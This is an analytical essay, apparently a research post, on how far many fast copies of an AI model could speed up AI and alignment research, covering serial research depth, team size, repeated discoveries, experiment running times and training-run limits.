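In a space with very many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any point the team chooses without knowing that direction. In the first round, *v*<sub>*i*</sub>·*x* is therefore close to zero for every direction and every trial. The terms −*iγ* then make the first number the largest in every trial, so the team learns only *v*<sub>1</sub> from the whole batch. In the next round the team can move away from *v*<sub>1</sub> and discover *v*<sub>2</sub>, but it still knows nothing about *v*<sub>3</sub>. With high probability, each round reveals at most one new direction, and the team can't get close to the lowest point until it knows them all.

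Bubeck and colleagues modified the function to hide the directions better, and proved that with high probability every point the team tries in *N* rounds satisfies

*f*(*x*) − *f*\* ≥ 1/(4√*N*)

where *f*\* is the lowest height. This holds for *N* up to roughly √*d*, ignoring logarithmic factors. After 100 rounds the error is still at least 1/40, and getting this lower limit down to 1/80 takes 400 rounds. Gradient descent, which simply follows the slope downhill with one trial per round, improves at the same rate, so the huge batches can gain at most a constant factor. In the staged example, 100 copies could at least cover two stages in a round. Here even *d*<sup>10</sup> trials per round don't let the team skip a single direction.

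Large batches do help a team that needs a more precise answer and can run more than about √*d* rounds. They can also help a great deal with other kinds of problem, such as combinatorial optimisation, the search for the best combination of separate items. Balkanski (2018) notes in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* that researchers had recently found methods for these problems that need exponentially fewer rounds.

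### How much of this applies to research

These theorems concern the worst case in a precisely defined class of problems. Liu and colleagues accept that a parallel method may solve most cases that arise in practice, or give a good enough approximate answer. The function in Nemirovski's proof is also unusually hard to learn from, because its directions are random and none gives any clue to the next. Researchers usually have some theory of what they are studying, and anyone who could work out the hidden directions from a theory could calculate the lowest point without any trials.

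Good predictions can reduce the time a chain of steps takes, even when each step depends on the one before. Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, studied methods that guess all *T* states of a changing system at once, then repeatedly correct the whole sequence. If small disturbances die out, the time needed grows no faster than (log *T*)<sup>2</sup>, which is about 400 for a million steps, ignoring constant factors. If small disturbances grow, early errors throw off all the later states, and the method needs many more corrections.

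Research within a settled paradigm is probably more predictable, so preparing the next experiments early should work better there than in the search for a new paradigm.

Good judgment also makes copies more valuable by reducing the number of options they have to try. In the staged example, if researchers could discard eight of the ten options at each stage, only 2<sup>12</sup>, or 4,096, paths would remain, and a company with 200,000 copies could try them all in one round. A good simulator could also weed out bad options using little compute. But the judgment has to be very reliable. If researchers wrongly discard the right option one time in ten, the right path survives all 12 stages only 28% of the time. A team working stage by stage would notice when neither remaining option worked and go back to the other eight, which would add about one round on average. A team that tried all the paths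 together might learn only that all 4,096 had failed.

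## Whether conceptual work divides among many researchers

In the 12-stage example, researchers could list ten options for each stage before trying any of them. A field that needs a new paradigm may be unable to list its options, because nobody yet has the concepts to describe them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, argued in 2022 that forming the right concepts takes years of continuous work, and that hiring more people hardly shortens it. He was writing about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend.

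Soares (2022), in *A note about differential technological development*, imagined that aligning an AI with general human-level abilities would take 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 could be split into five-year pieces, which 180 people could finish in five years. Soares thought it more realistic that this part would take 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years would consist of four 25-year pieces, none of which could be shortened by adding people.

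The project therefore takes at least 25 years rather than 100, because four researchers can work on the long pieces at the same time. Forty people are enough to reach that minimum, since 36 of them can complete five short pieces each while the other four work on the long ones. Adding more researchers would save no time, even if they were 200,000 copies working at human speed. Soares concluded that if such an AI is 26 years away, bringing it two years closer would be fatal, even if doing so also completed all 900 person-years of the divisible work.

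Soares's numbers were only illustrations, but he had reasons to expect long pieces of work. Many people can observe an AI system's behavior at the same time, so that kind of work divides well. Deciding which concepts to use in thinking about minds is harder to divide. Soares thought that general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry each required one researcher to withdraw for several years and rework many connected ideas. Parts of such a job are hard to delegate, presumably because a helper would need to understand a framework that the researcher hasn't finished inventing.

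Soares also argued that some changes of framing take a generation. In his account, a technical field often grows up around subtly wrong concepts but still produces useful tools, and a younger generation learns these tools early enough to use them in a completely different approach. He saw this pattern in mathematical analysis, metamathematics and quantum physics. If alignment needed three such changes, five years would hardly be enough however large the field became, and even 25 seemed fast to him.

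### Leading researchers who do not "stack"

In a companion essay, Soares said that researchers "stack" if a team four times as large finishes in about a quarter of the time. Leading alignment researchers did not seem to stack. Anyone who arrived with the vision to lead a research programme started a new one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, for example, pursued separate programmes, and neither sped up the other. Soares estimated that assistants and a like-minded colleague or two might double a leader's speed. Several attempts to get leaders to work in the same direction had failed.

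In the extreme case, every leader's approach would take 30 years, so the field would need 30 years from the day the first leader began, however many joined later. Soares conceded that real approaches would take different lengths of time, so extra leaders would help a little. How much they help depends on how widely those times vary. Suppose the times follow a normal distribution with a mean of 30 years and a standard deviation of five, and everyone starts together. The quickest of 100 independent approaches would take about 17 years on average, and the quickest of 200,000 about seven. If three quarters of the variance came from intuitions that all the copies share, the quickest of 200,000 would take about 19 years. These figures depend on the far tail of an invented distribution, so they show only how much variety matters.

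The failure to stack may also be due more to the small size of fields than to the nature of conceptual work. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, a thread on the discussion site LessWrong, collected ideas for getting around Soares's argument. Nathan Helm-Burger, a contributor who had worked in academia, guessed that between one in 200 and one in 1,000 pairs of competent researchers would frame a new problem similarly and get on well enough to make each other more productive. Ten researchers form 45 pairs, so on this guess the chance of at least one good match is between 4% and 20%. A thousand researchers form about 500,000 pairs, which would include 500 to 2,500 good matches.

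Copies of the same model should frame a problem similarly. Epoch AI adds that they presumably won't be tempted to leave and found competing companies, as human researchers often do. Their contributions may therefore add up better than those of human leaders, although some steps within their shared approach would still have to wait for others. But their similarity also makes them less likely to find a different approach. A company could prompt or train groups of copies to start from different assumptions, but nobody knows whether their approaches would differ as much as those of Yudkowsky and Christiano.

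### Applying the argument to AI paradigms

People who expect alignment to need long chains of insights may not expect the same of AI in general. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013) used the phrase "total serial research depth" for the theory needed to make a self-improving AI safe. He expected work on unsafe AI to divide better among researchers, because its developers could cobble together many pieces and rely more on computing power. Christiano objected that Yudkowsky's wider conclusion, that slower economic growth might be good for AI safety, depended on many claims that were unlikely to all be true.

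A commenter on Soares's post asked what the toy model would look like for building AI without aligning it. The commenter suspected that Soares would include few or no serial years, because current methods might be enough.

That answer would not settle how long a new paradigm takes. Developers can make AI much more powerful by improving deep learning, but a new paradigm needs new concepts by definition, so it is among the kinds of work that Soares expected to be hard to divide. Yet researchers can test a candidate AI method on a hard task, adopt it if it succeeds, and work out why it succeeded afterwards. Alignment researchers have no equally direct way to test whether an idea will work on systems far more capable than today's. A new AI paradigm therefore seems less likely than a theory of alignment to have to wait for a 25-year piece of purely conceptual work.

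Another commenter noted that Soares's examples all came from mathematics and theory, and that engineering divides much better, as the faster technological progress of wartime suggests. A respondent accepted the distinction but said that alignment was not yet a well-specified engineering problem, and that once somebody had worked out a framework, an enormous number of engineers could implement it and build on it in parallel. Both sides therefore expected many people to be able to help once a framework exists. In the toy model, nine tenths of the labour divides well, but the project still takes 25 years because of the other tenth.

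Another objection was that labelling work as serial or parallel assumes someone already knows how to allocate researchers, but that knowledge may depend on the results of parallel work. This gives copies a more useful role in conceptual research than the toy model allows. Thousands of experiments might show which concept is flawed, so the researcher who replaces it could start years earlier.

In the LessWrong thread, Brendan Long proposed having other people cook and mow the lawn for the researcher, and asking experts questions instead of spending time looking up the answers. If such tasks take half of a researcher's time, handing them off could cut 25 years to about 12, close to the doubling of speed that Soares thought possible. An automated researcher has no household chores, but other copies could still do its reading and calculations.

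Helm-Burger suggested setting up a hundred or a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine-learning theorist and a manager, and guessed that perhaps 1% would succeed. The thread's author replied that this only runs many serial attempts in parallel. Extra teams make a success more likely, but the successful team may take just as long as it would have alone.

### Do new ideas have to wait for a new generation?

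Soares quoted the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. If so, part of the delay comes from the length of human careers, and automated researchers might avoid it. Katja Grace made a related point in *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a reply to Yudkowsky. When researchers become more productive, one person can do in sequence what several would otherwise have done in parallel, before a successor has to start learning from the beginning. An automated researcher working at fifty times human speed could do forty years of thinking in under ten months. It would not have to retire afterwards, and new copies would not need years of education.

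However, a new copy is not young in the sense that matters to Soares, because its training has already taught it the field's literature, including any subtly wrong concepts. A company could train a new model on different material, or reward it for questioning the usual assumptions, but that would take time.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested Planck's remark in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* by studying 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had recently published with 31,142 similar subfields of scientists who were still alive. After a scientist died, former collaborators published less in the subfield, while other scientists published markedly more. The 2015 working paper put the increase among non-collaborators at 8.6% on average. These newcomers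 drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited.

The newcomers mostly came from other fields, so the subfields did not have to wait for a new generation. Outsiders were apparently reluctant to challenge a star in the star's own subfield. The stars did not seem to have used their power over grants and journals to keep people out. In some subfields, the star's close collaborators could still discourage newcomers after the star died. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long".

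This supports only a weak version of Planck's remark. An 8.6% increase in papers is far from a revolution, and the study covers normal science within the settled paradigm of molecular biology. Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier studies found little support for the idea that established scientists accept paradigm-shifting ideas more slowly than novices do. They also warn against applying their results to sciences with very small or very large teams. A company can tell copies to challenge the leading approach, and the copies have no careers to protect. They may still defer to it because of their training, and evidence from the deaths of human scientists has little bearing on whether they do.

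### Crowded fields

If 200,000 copies each wrote one research report a week, nobody could read them all carefully. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argued that human science already has a similar problem. When too many papers appear, busy readers judge new work by how it relates to papers they already know, so authors present their work in relation to those papers. New ideas also compete for attention, and perhaps none gets enough to change the field.

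Chu and Evans compared fields of different sizes, using 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations in 241 subjects between 1960 and 2014. The correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's was about 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in a field with 100,000. In electrical engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year and 16.7% when it published 100,000. Successful papers in small fields typically took nine years to join the 0.1% most cited. In the largest fields, the few papers that joined them usually took less than a year, which suggests that ideas no longer spread gradually from reader to reader.

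These are correlations, and the causation may run the other way. Chu and Evans acknowledge that a new field may explore many directions until it finds a productive set of central papers, which then allows the field to grow. The correlation with field size remained when they accounted for the passage of time, but they could not rule out this explanation.

A stable list of famous papers also doesn't prove that a field has stopped advancing. The most-cited paper in molecular biology since 1982 describes a way to measure small amounts of protein. Biologists kept citing the method while learning a great deal about other things.

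In the blog post *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), the physicist Steve Hsu found the slowdown very plausible but suggested that new tools, such as deep learning, can still spread quickly if a small laboratory can easily check that they work. Hsu thinks new theories and paradigms have a harder time in large fields because careers there depend more on social dynamics than on insight. AI copies would not need careers, but they would still have limited attention, although a company could assign many of them to check and summarise the others' work. This should work best for ideas that can be tested easily and worst for concepts whose value becomes clear only after years of use.

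### Small teams and large ones

Some researchers have also asked whether large teams are worse at finding new directions. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, examined more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. The dataset had grown to 65 million by the time *Nature* published the study in 2019. They used a disruption index based on how later papers cite a paper:

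*D* = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*)

*F* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and *R* is the number that cite only the references. A score near 1 means that later authors stopped citing the older work, and a score near −1 means that they cite the paper together with its references.

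In the 2017 version of the study by Wu and colleagues, the disruption of papers fell by 70% as teams grew from one person to fifty. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a highly cited paper, but their papers were 72% more likely to be highly disruptive. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained when the study compared papers by the same scientist and controlled for their content, so differences between the people who join large teams and those who work alone explain only part of the effect.

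Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that most of the effect comes from the index itself. Large teams cite more references, so a later paper that cites their work is more likely to also cite one of those references, which moves it from *F* to *B* and lowers the score. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists matched those of solo authors, disruption rose with team size. They also devised a measure that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the scores. It ranks a randomly chosen Nobel-winning paper above an ordinary one 98% of the time, compared with 73% for the original index. On the new measure, average disruption rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

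Lingfei Wu, one of the original authors, had already defended the finding in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025), which reports that it holds after allowing for the number of references, the number of citations and the date. The paper adds that counting only five years of citations can make large teams look more disruptive, because disruptive work by small teams often takes a decade or more to be noticed. But Huang and Xie found the advantage for large teams in their adjusted data even when they counted thirty years of citations.

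Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) then criticised the new measure in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. A reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper itself can't produce a negative score, and most papers cite many obscure references, so the average is biased upwards. The original index gives negative scores to 107 of 511 Nobel-winning papers, and the new measure makes 106 of those positive. Lin and colleagues found that, among papers with equally long reference lists, larger teams more often produced work with extremely low disruption scores. This is good evidence that large teams do more of the work that builds on existing ideas, but it doesn't show that they produce fewer disruptive papers, since a group can have more papers at both extremes.

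So far, whether large teams appear more or less disruptive depends on the measure. The original study is also weak evidence about AI, because its data left out conference proceedings, where computer scientists publish much of their work, and because computing was among the few fields that didn't fit the pattern. Even if large teams are less disruptive, a company with 200,000 copies could organise them as 50,000 teams of four, so the disadvantage would not limit how many copies it could use.

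Another of the 2017 results may apply better to copies. Larger teams combined ideas from more distant fields, but only up to about eight to ten members. Beyond that size, surprising combinations became rarer. Wu and colleagues suggest that such combinations are more likely to be published when a few people have experience in both fields than when that experience is spread across many people. Each copy of an AI model trained on the literature of every field has much of that breadth.

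### Discoveries made more than once

Several people often make the same discovery at about the same time. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). Robert Merton discussed 264 in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. Merton thought that repeated discovery was the normal pattern, and that many discoveries seem unique only because other researchers stopped when they learned that somebody had beaten them. A later example is backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, which was invented several times.

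A natural explanation is that a discovery becomes possible once its prerequisites arrive, and that several people are then close enough to make it. This supports the idea of long chains of dependent steps, but it weakens Soares's picture of an irreplaceable lone thinker. If three people reach a result within a few years of each other, the missing prerequisites were the main obstacle, and losing one of the three would have delayed the result very little.

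Derek de Solla Price, in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), compared Merton's cases with what chance would produce. If 1,000 blindfolded people each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples, about 368 apples are left untouched, 368 have one person reaching for them, 184 have two and 61 have three. The ratio of doubles to triples is three to one, close to the 3.5 to one in Merton's list.

We can use this model to estimate how much extra researchers would speed up a chain of discoveries. Suppose everyone reaches for an apple once a season, and each apple in the chain ripens only after someone has picked the one before it. With one person per ripe apple, there is a 63% chance each season that someone picks it, so each step takes about 1.6 seasons on average. With ten people per apple, nearly every step takes one season, which is the minimum. Adding people can therefore make the chain at most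 about 1.6 times faster, although faster researchers could also shorten the season.

Merton's list is too incomplete for that figure to count as a measurement. It omits researchers who drop a project after being beaten, so there may already be more than one researcher per available discovery, in which case adding more would help even less. On the other hand, it also omits discoveries that were possible for decades but that nobody thought to look for. Copies could help much more with those, if their training lets them see what people missed. A list of repeated discoveries also can't show how long the field would otherwise have waited for those that only one researcher made.

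Repeated discoveries are also often less alike than they seem. Kuhn studied twelve people credited with discovering the conservation of energy in the early nineteenth century and found that no two of them had said quite the same thing. In 1995, three groups reported Bose–Einstein condensation, an unusual state of very cold matter, in three different gases. According to Lin and colleagues, the sodium group's condensate was more than a hundred times larger than the first one, made from rubidium, and helped make the phenomenon something experimenters could study. The sodium group probably did little to bring forward the first discovery, but it sped up the work that followed.

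Copies that have the same training and read the same literature would probably notice a newly possible step at almost the same time. Because they can share their logs immediately, a company could keep a few of them on that step and move the rest to other steps. Whether the next paradigm would then arrive sooner depends on how many of its missing prerequisites researchers can work on at once.

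## Faster thinking and the running time of experiments

Even if the missing prerequisites have to come one after another, a company could reach them sooner with faster copies. How much sooner depends on how much of their time researchers spend thinking rather than waiting for experiments, since faster thinking does not make an experiment run faster.

A simple model treats research as a series of cycles. In each cycle a researcher thinks about the last result, prepares an experiment and runs it, and no cycle can start until the one before has finished. For *n* cycles,

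time = *n* × (*h*/*s* + *r*)

where *h* is the time a human would spend on thought and preparation in each cycle, *s* is the researcher's serial speed compared with a human's, and *r* is the running time of the experiment. Suppose a project needs 30 cycles, each with six weeks of thought and two weeks of testing.

| Serial speed | Testing per cycle | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2 weeks | 240 weeks | 1 |
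| 50 times human | 2 weeks | 64 weeks | 3.8 |
| Unlimited | 2 weeks | 60 weeks | 4 |
| Human | 0.2 weeks | 186 weeks | 1.3 |
| 50 times human | 0.2 weeks | just under 10 weeks | 25 |

Thinking fifty times as fast cuts six weeks of thought to about 20 hours, but the whole project becomes less than four times as fast. Shortening the tests alone helps even less, because the thinking would still take 180 weeks. The two changes together make the project 25 times as fast.

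Fast researchers could also use their speed to think more about each experiment. At fifty times human speed, ten times as much thought takes 1.2 weeks per cycle. If the extra thought halved the number of cycles, the project would take 48 weeks instead of 64. But a commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* suspected that thinking longer about an experiment has steeply diminishing returns, and that researchers learn to choose good experiments mainly by running them.

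The number of copies doesn't appear in the formula. Extra copies could share the preparation, which lowers *h*, or test several options in the same round, which lowers *n*. They shorten *r* only if they find a quicker way to run the experiment.

### Three imaginary companies

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* offers another way to judge the gain, without estimating how long each part of research takes. It compares three companies, SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp.

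| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Mixed, as at a leading company that has hired fast | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100s (Nvidia AI chips) | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

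AutomatedCorp's fifty years represent one calendar year at fifty times human speed, so the table spreads one year's use of 10 million chips over those fifty years.

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in at most a tenth of its year. AutomatedCorp has about as large an advantage over NormalCorp as NormalCorp has over SlowCorp, and an even larger one in staff, so it should be at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. Anyone who disagrees has to explain why human researchers happen to work at the speed where slowing down would greatly reduce progress but speeding up would barely increase it.

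The post considers several possible explanations. Extra workers may add less and less, so SlowCorp loses only four fifths of the staff while AutomatedCorp gains fifty times as many. A week may also be unnaturally short, because people need time to start a project and switch between tasks. Greenblatt suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks to compensate, and adds that some work may be just as hard to fit into one year. The comparison may also be uneven because a few outstanding researchers matter more than a better median, and SlowCorp loses them while AutomatedCorp mostly improves everyone else.

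Greenblatt also replies more generally by imagining aliens who think fifty times as slowly as people. They could draw up the same table, and for them the step to AutomatedCorp would be like our step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. Unless we know something specific about how AI research works at our speed, we have no more reason than the aliens to think that the gains are about to run out.

The cycle formula is an example of such specific knowledge. With two-week tests, each cycle would take the aliens 302 weeks and people eight, so thinking at human speed would make the aliens' cycles almost 38 times as fast. If people's thinking also became fifty times as fast, their cycles would be less than four times as fast. But the aliens would have little reason to finish a test in two weeks when the thinking takes almost six years. They might run it on a few chips for a year. People who suddenly thought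 fifty times as fast would have a strong reason to shorten their tests, so today's two weeks may be a poor guide to what they could achieve.

The thought experiment doesn't show how far AI researchers who think faster could shorten experiments, because it leaves out any difference in how long a computation can run. Under its literal terms, AutomatedCorp could spend five of its fifty years training a model on 50,000 H100s. A real company would have to fit the same run into a tenth of a year on 2.5 million H100s, which works only if the run divides well enough among the chips.

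The mismatch between SlowCorp and today's research methods also weakens the comparison. A commenter pointed out that SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s for each researcher, and that nobody there would know how to use that many. This exaggerates SlowCorp's handicap without giving AutomatedCorp a matching benefit, so the comparison doesn't support a particular figure such as Greenblatt's 20.

### How far chips can compress a training run

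A training run consists of many small updates made one after another. In each update, the model processes a batch of examples and the training program calculates how to change each weight to reduce the errors. The next batch has to use the changed weights. The steps within an update are also sequential, because data pass through the network's layers one at a time and the error signals then pass back in reverse order.

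Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, studied how these dependencies limit the size of a run. Chips can divide up a batch, a layer's arithmetic or the layers themselves, but they then have to exchange results, and with enough chips this takes longer than the calculations. In a three-month run, the chips available at the time start to sit idle much more often above about 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic). A three-month run of more than about 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP is impossible, because the chain of updates would not finish in time however many chips the company had.

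The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP according to Epoch AI, a twentieth of the lower limit. Current runs therefore take so long mainly because of arithmetic that more chips could share, rather than because of serial depth. An illustrative run with 500,000 updates and 100 layers has 100 million dependent steps, counting the forward and backward passes. If each step takes at least a tenth of a millisecond, the whole chain takes at least about three hours, and most of the remaining running time is arithmetic that could be split across more chips.

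This lets a company turn parallel computing into faster cycles. Suppose it has ten experiments that would each take ten weeks on a tenth of its chips. If it instead gives all the chips to one experiment at a time, each takes a week. All ten still finish in ten weeks, but each can build on the results of earlier ones.

Using more chips to shorten a training run works only while the chips stay busy, and shorter runs have a lower maximum size. Using more chips on each update usually requires larger batches, and beyond some size, enlarging the batch does little to reduce the number of updates. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that better connections between chips could raise the maximum run size by at most a factor of about 100. Exceeding that would take methods that work with much larger batches, or models with fewer and wider layers, and both may be hard to achieve. Their estimates also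 assume networks roughly like today's. A new paradigm could have quite different limits, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects one whose training runs are short.

So far, training runs have become longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of notable models has grown by a factor of 1.2 a year since 2010. Its records for 2010 and 2011 include runs of a few hours, several of one to four days, and one of three weeks. If the trend held until 2026, the typical run became about 18 times as long as in 2010.

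Companies partly choose how long their training runs last. Epoch AI's "Longest Training Run" model assumes that a company picks the length that gets the most computing per dollar before a fixed deadline. Starting later leaves less time for the run but lets the company use better chips and methods. In a simplified version where efficiency doubles every year, the best length is about 17 months. If efficiency improved ten times as fast, it would be about seven weeks. Automation could therefore make long runs less attractive by making them obsolete sooner. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* found that past runs were consistent with all but the shortest of the model's upper limits. However, it also found that the data did not support the model's assumptions about researchers' behaviour, so the seven-week figure is only an illustration.

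### What researchers expected to slow them down

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. In March 2024, the interviewers asked them to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies with the same skills but 30 times the thinking speed. In this scenario, the copies had their own chips, and computing power for experiments kept growing at its recent rate.

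Most of the five named the running time of experiments as the main limit. One said limited computing power was already holding back research, because there was a backlog of experiments to run. The five still gave widely different numerical estimates.

| Researcher | Speed-up of a past project | Speed-up of AI progress | Effect of using smaller experiments where possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 over 3 years' progress, 3 over 30 | 5% faster |
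| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 | More than removing all bugs, itself worth 1.5 to 2 times |
| 3 | 8 to 11, perhaps far more | 20 | 10 times faster |
| 4 | 10 | 10 over 3 years' progress, about 3 over 10 | "massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 over 3 years' progress, 5 to 10 over 10 | 15% to 20% faster |

The researchers more likely disagreed about how much AI could change the experiments themselves than about how much of the original time experiments took up. Researcher 3 expected large savings from smaller experiments and better allocation of resources, while Researcher 1 expected little from either. If automation changed only thinking speed, the cycle formula implies that experiments took up about two thirds of the original time for a 1.5-fold gain, but only 2% for a 20-fold gain.

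They also disagreed about experimental design. One thought competent people already choose experiments well, and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could do. Another suggested that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, and that automated researchers might pick more of them. Some counted a well-run experiment that answers the wrong question as a bug, in which case removing all bugs would save a lot of computing.

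One researcher expected a shift within three to ten years comparable to the invention of the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and thought copies would greatly speed up the exploratory work. Another pointed out that robotics, protein folding and fusion control need data from the physical world, which would arrive much more slowly than the copies could think. In those fields, the best use of the copies might be to build laboratories that return results faster.

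Five people from the interviewers' own networks are a small sample, and Forethought considers them most representative of researchers who expect fast progress. They also gave their estimates before anyone had much experience with AI agents that run experiments.

More recent evidence also suggests that computing matters. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of Anthropic's recent speed-up, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more chips. Counting the effect of those chips separately brings AI's share below half. Tadepalli's illustrative model makes progress proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × computing<sup>0.45</sup>. With the same computing, fifty times as much labour would make progress about 8.6 times as fast. Unlike the cycle formula, this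 model puts no upper limit on the speed-up from labour alone, so it assumes that researchers can always find a way around a shortage of chips.

### Can small experiments replace large ones?

Researchers already test most ideas on small models first. Several people Forethought interviewed thought that copies would speed up this work most, since writing the code often takes longer than running it. But some methods help only large models. One interviewee said that learning from human feedback, which made chatbots useful, works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2.

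Commenters on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* disagreed about the same issue. Greenblatt had considered whether research might be like growing wheat, where a hundredth of the water would ruin the crop but a hundred times as much would hardly help. He doubted that computing and labour were so finely balanced, because the computing used in AI research had grown more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025. A commenter replied that the number of experiments near the size of the largest models limits progress, and that this number had not grown because the largest models had grown too.

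Greenblatt suggested that automated researchers could aim for a smaller final model and run many experiments near that size. A training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP instead of 10<sup>28</sup> would give up a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which might be worthwhile if research then went much faster. The commenter found this plausible but doubted that anyone could have developed reasoning models or tool use by experimenting on GPT-2, which may have been too weak to show any effect.

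Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested how much the benefit of a new method depends on scale. They started from an estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed improvements one at a time from a small Transformer, they found that most saved less than half the computing. All the changes they tested gave a combined gain of less than tenfold.

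Gundlach and colleagues then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older type of network that Transformers largely replaced in language modelling. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to 2023 computing budgets, they estimated that the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers reduced the computing needed by a factor of 352. The switch and a better way of dividing computing between model size and training data together accounted for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

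These figures depend on a long extrapolation, because the largest Transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. An earlier statistical analysis, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), concluded that this kind of scale-dependent improvement was negligible, but it inferred the gains from published models, while Gundlach and colleagues trained the competing designs themselves.

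Gundlach and colleagues warn that a major advance may look modest in small experiments, or even make small models worse. But in their own data the Transformer was already clearly better at the smallest sizes, so small experiments would have picked the right architecture, though they would have badly underestimated its value. How to divide computing between model size and data is a more worrying case. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting a smaller share of extra computing into data than turned out to be best, partly because they had studied small models. Other researchers corrected this in 2022. A company that relied on small experiments could make the same kind of mistake much faster, but would still need a large run to discover it.

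*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers a simple model of the extreme case, in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further has no effect until the company gets more chips. The paper also suggests a less discouraging explanation for the historical pattern. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large models because they expected to have more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, they might look for methods that work well at a fixed size.

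Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale dependence exaggerates how fast algorithms improve with computing power held constant, but thinks the effect is small in companies' own measurements. In a hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP one year and 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> the next. The old methods would have needed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to match the new model, so the apparent gain is about 3.3-fold. At the old scale, the gain from the new methods might be 2.5-fold. The difference is modest because the company compares methods only a year apart, whereas historical studies include the effect of a decade of growth in computing power. But Davidson is guessing at how companies measure their progress, and asks them to publish the data.

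Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models, a measure of how well they predict text before later training. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan also argues that most of the recent growth in capabilities has come from algorithmic progress, and that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that amount in a single run.

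backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. A reply there adds that the word "most" does not rule out the very largest models having used more.

If Kaplan is right, the objection about near-frontier experiments weakens. A company that gets many more chips while its best models stay the same size can run more experiments near that size, or finish each one sooner. A hundred thousand H100s, each doing about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, would take about 29 days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The imaginary NormalCorp, with ten million, would take seven hours if it could keep them equally busy, though delays in moving data would probably prevent that.

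But 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is still thousands of times the 2023 budget that Gundlach and colleagues used in their extrapolation, so Kaplan's evidence doesn't show that truly small experiments are enough. Kaplan also calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it to run experiments, do reinforcement learning and generate training data.

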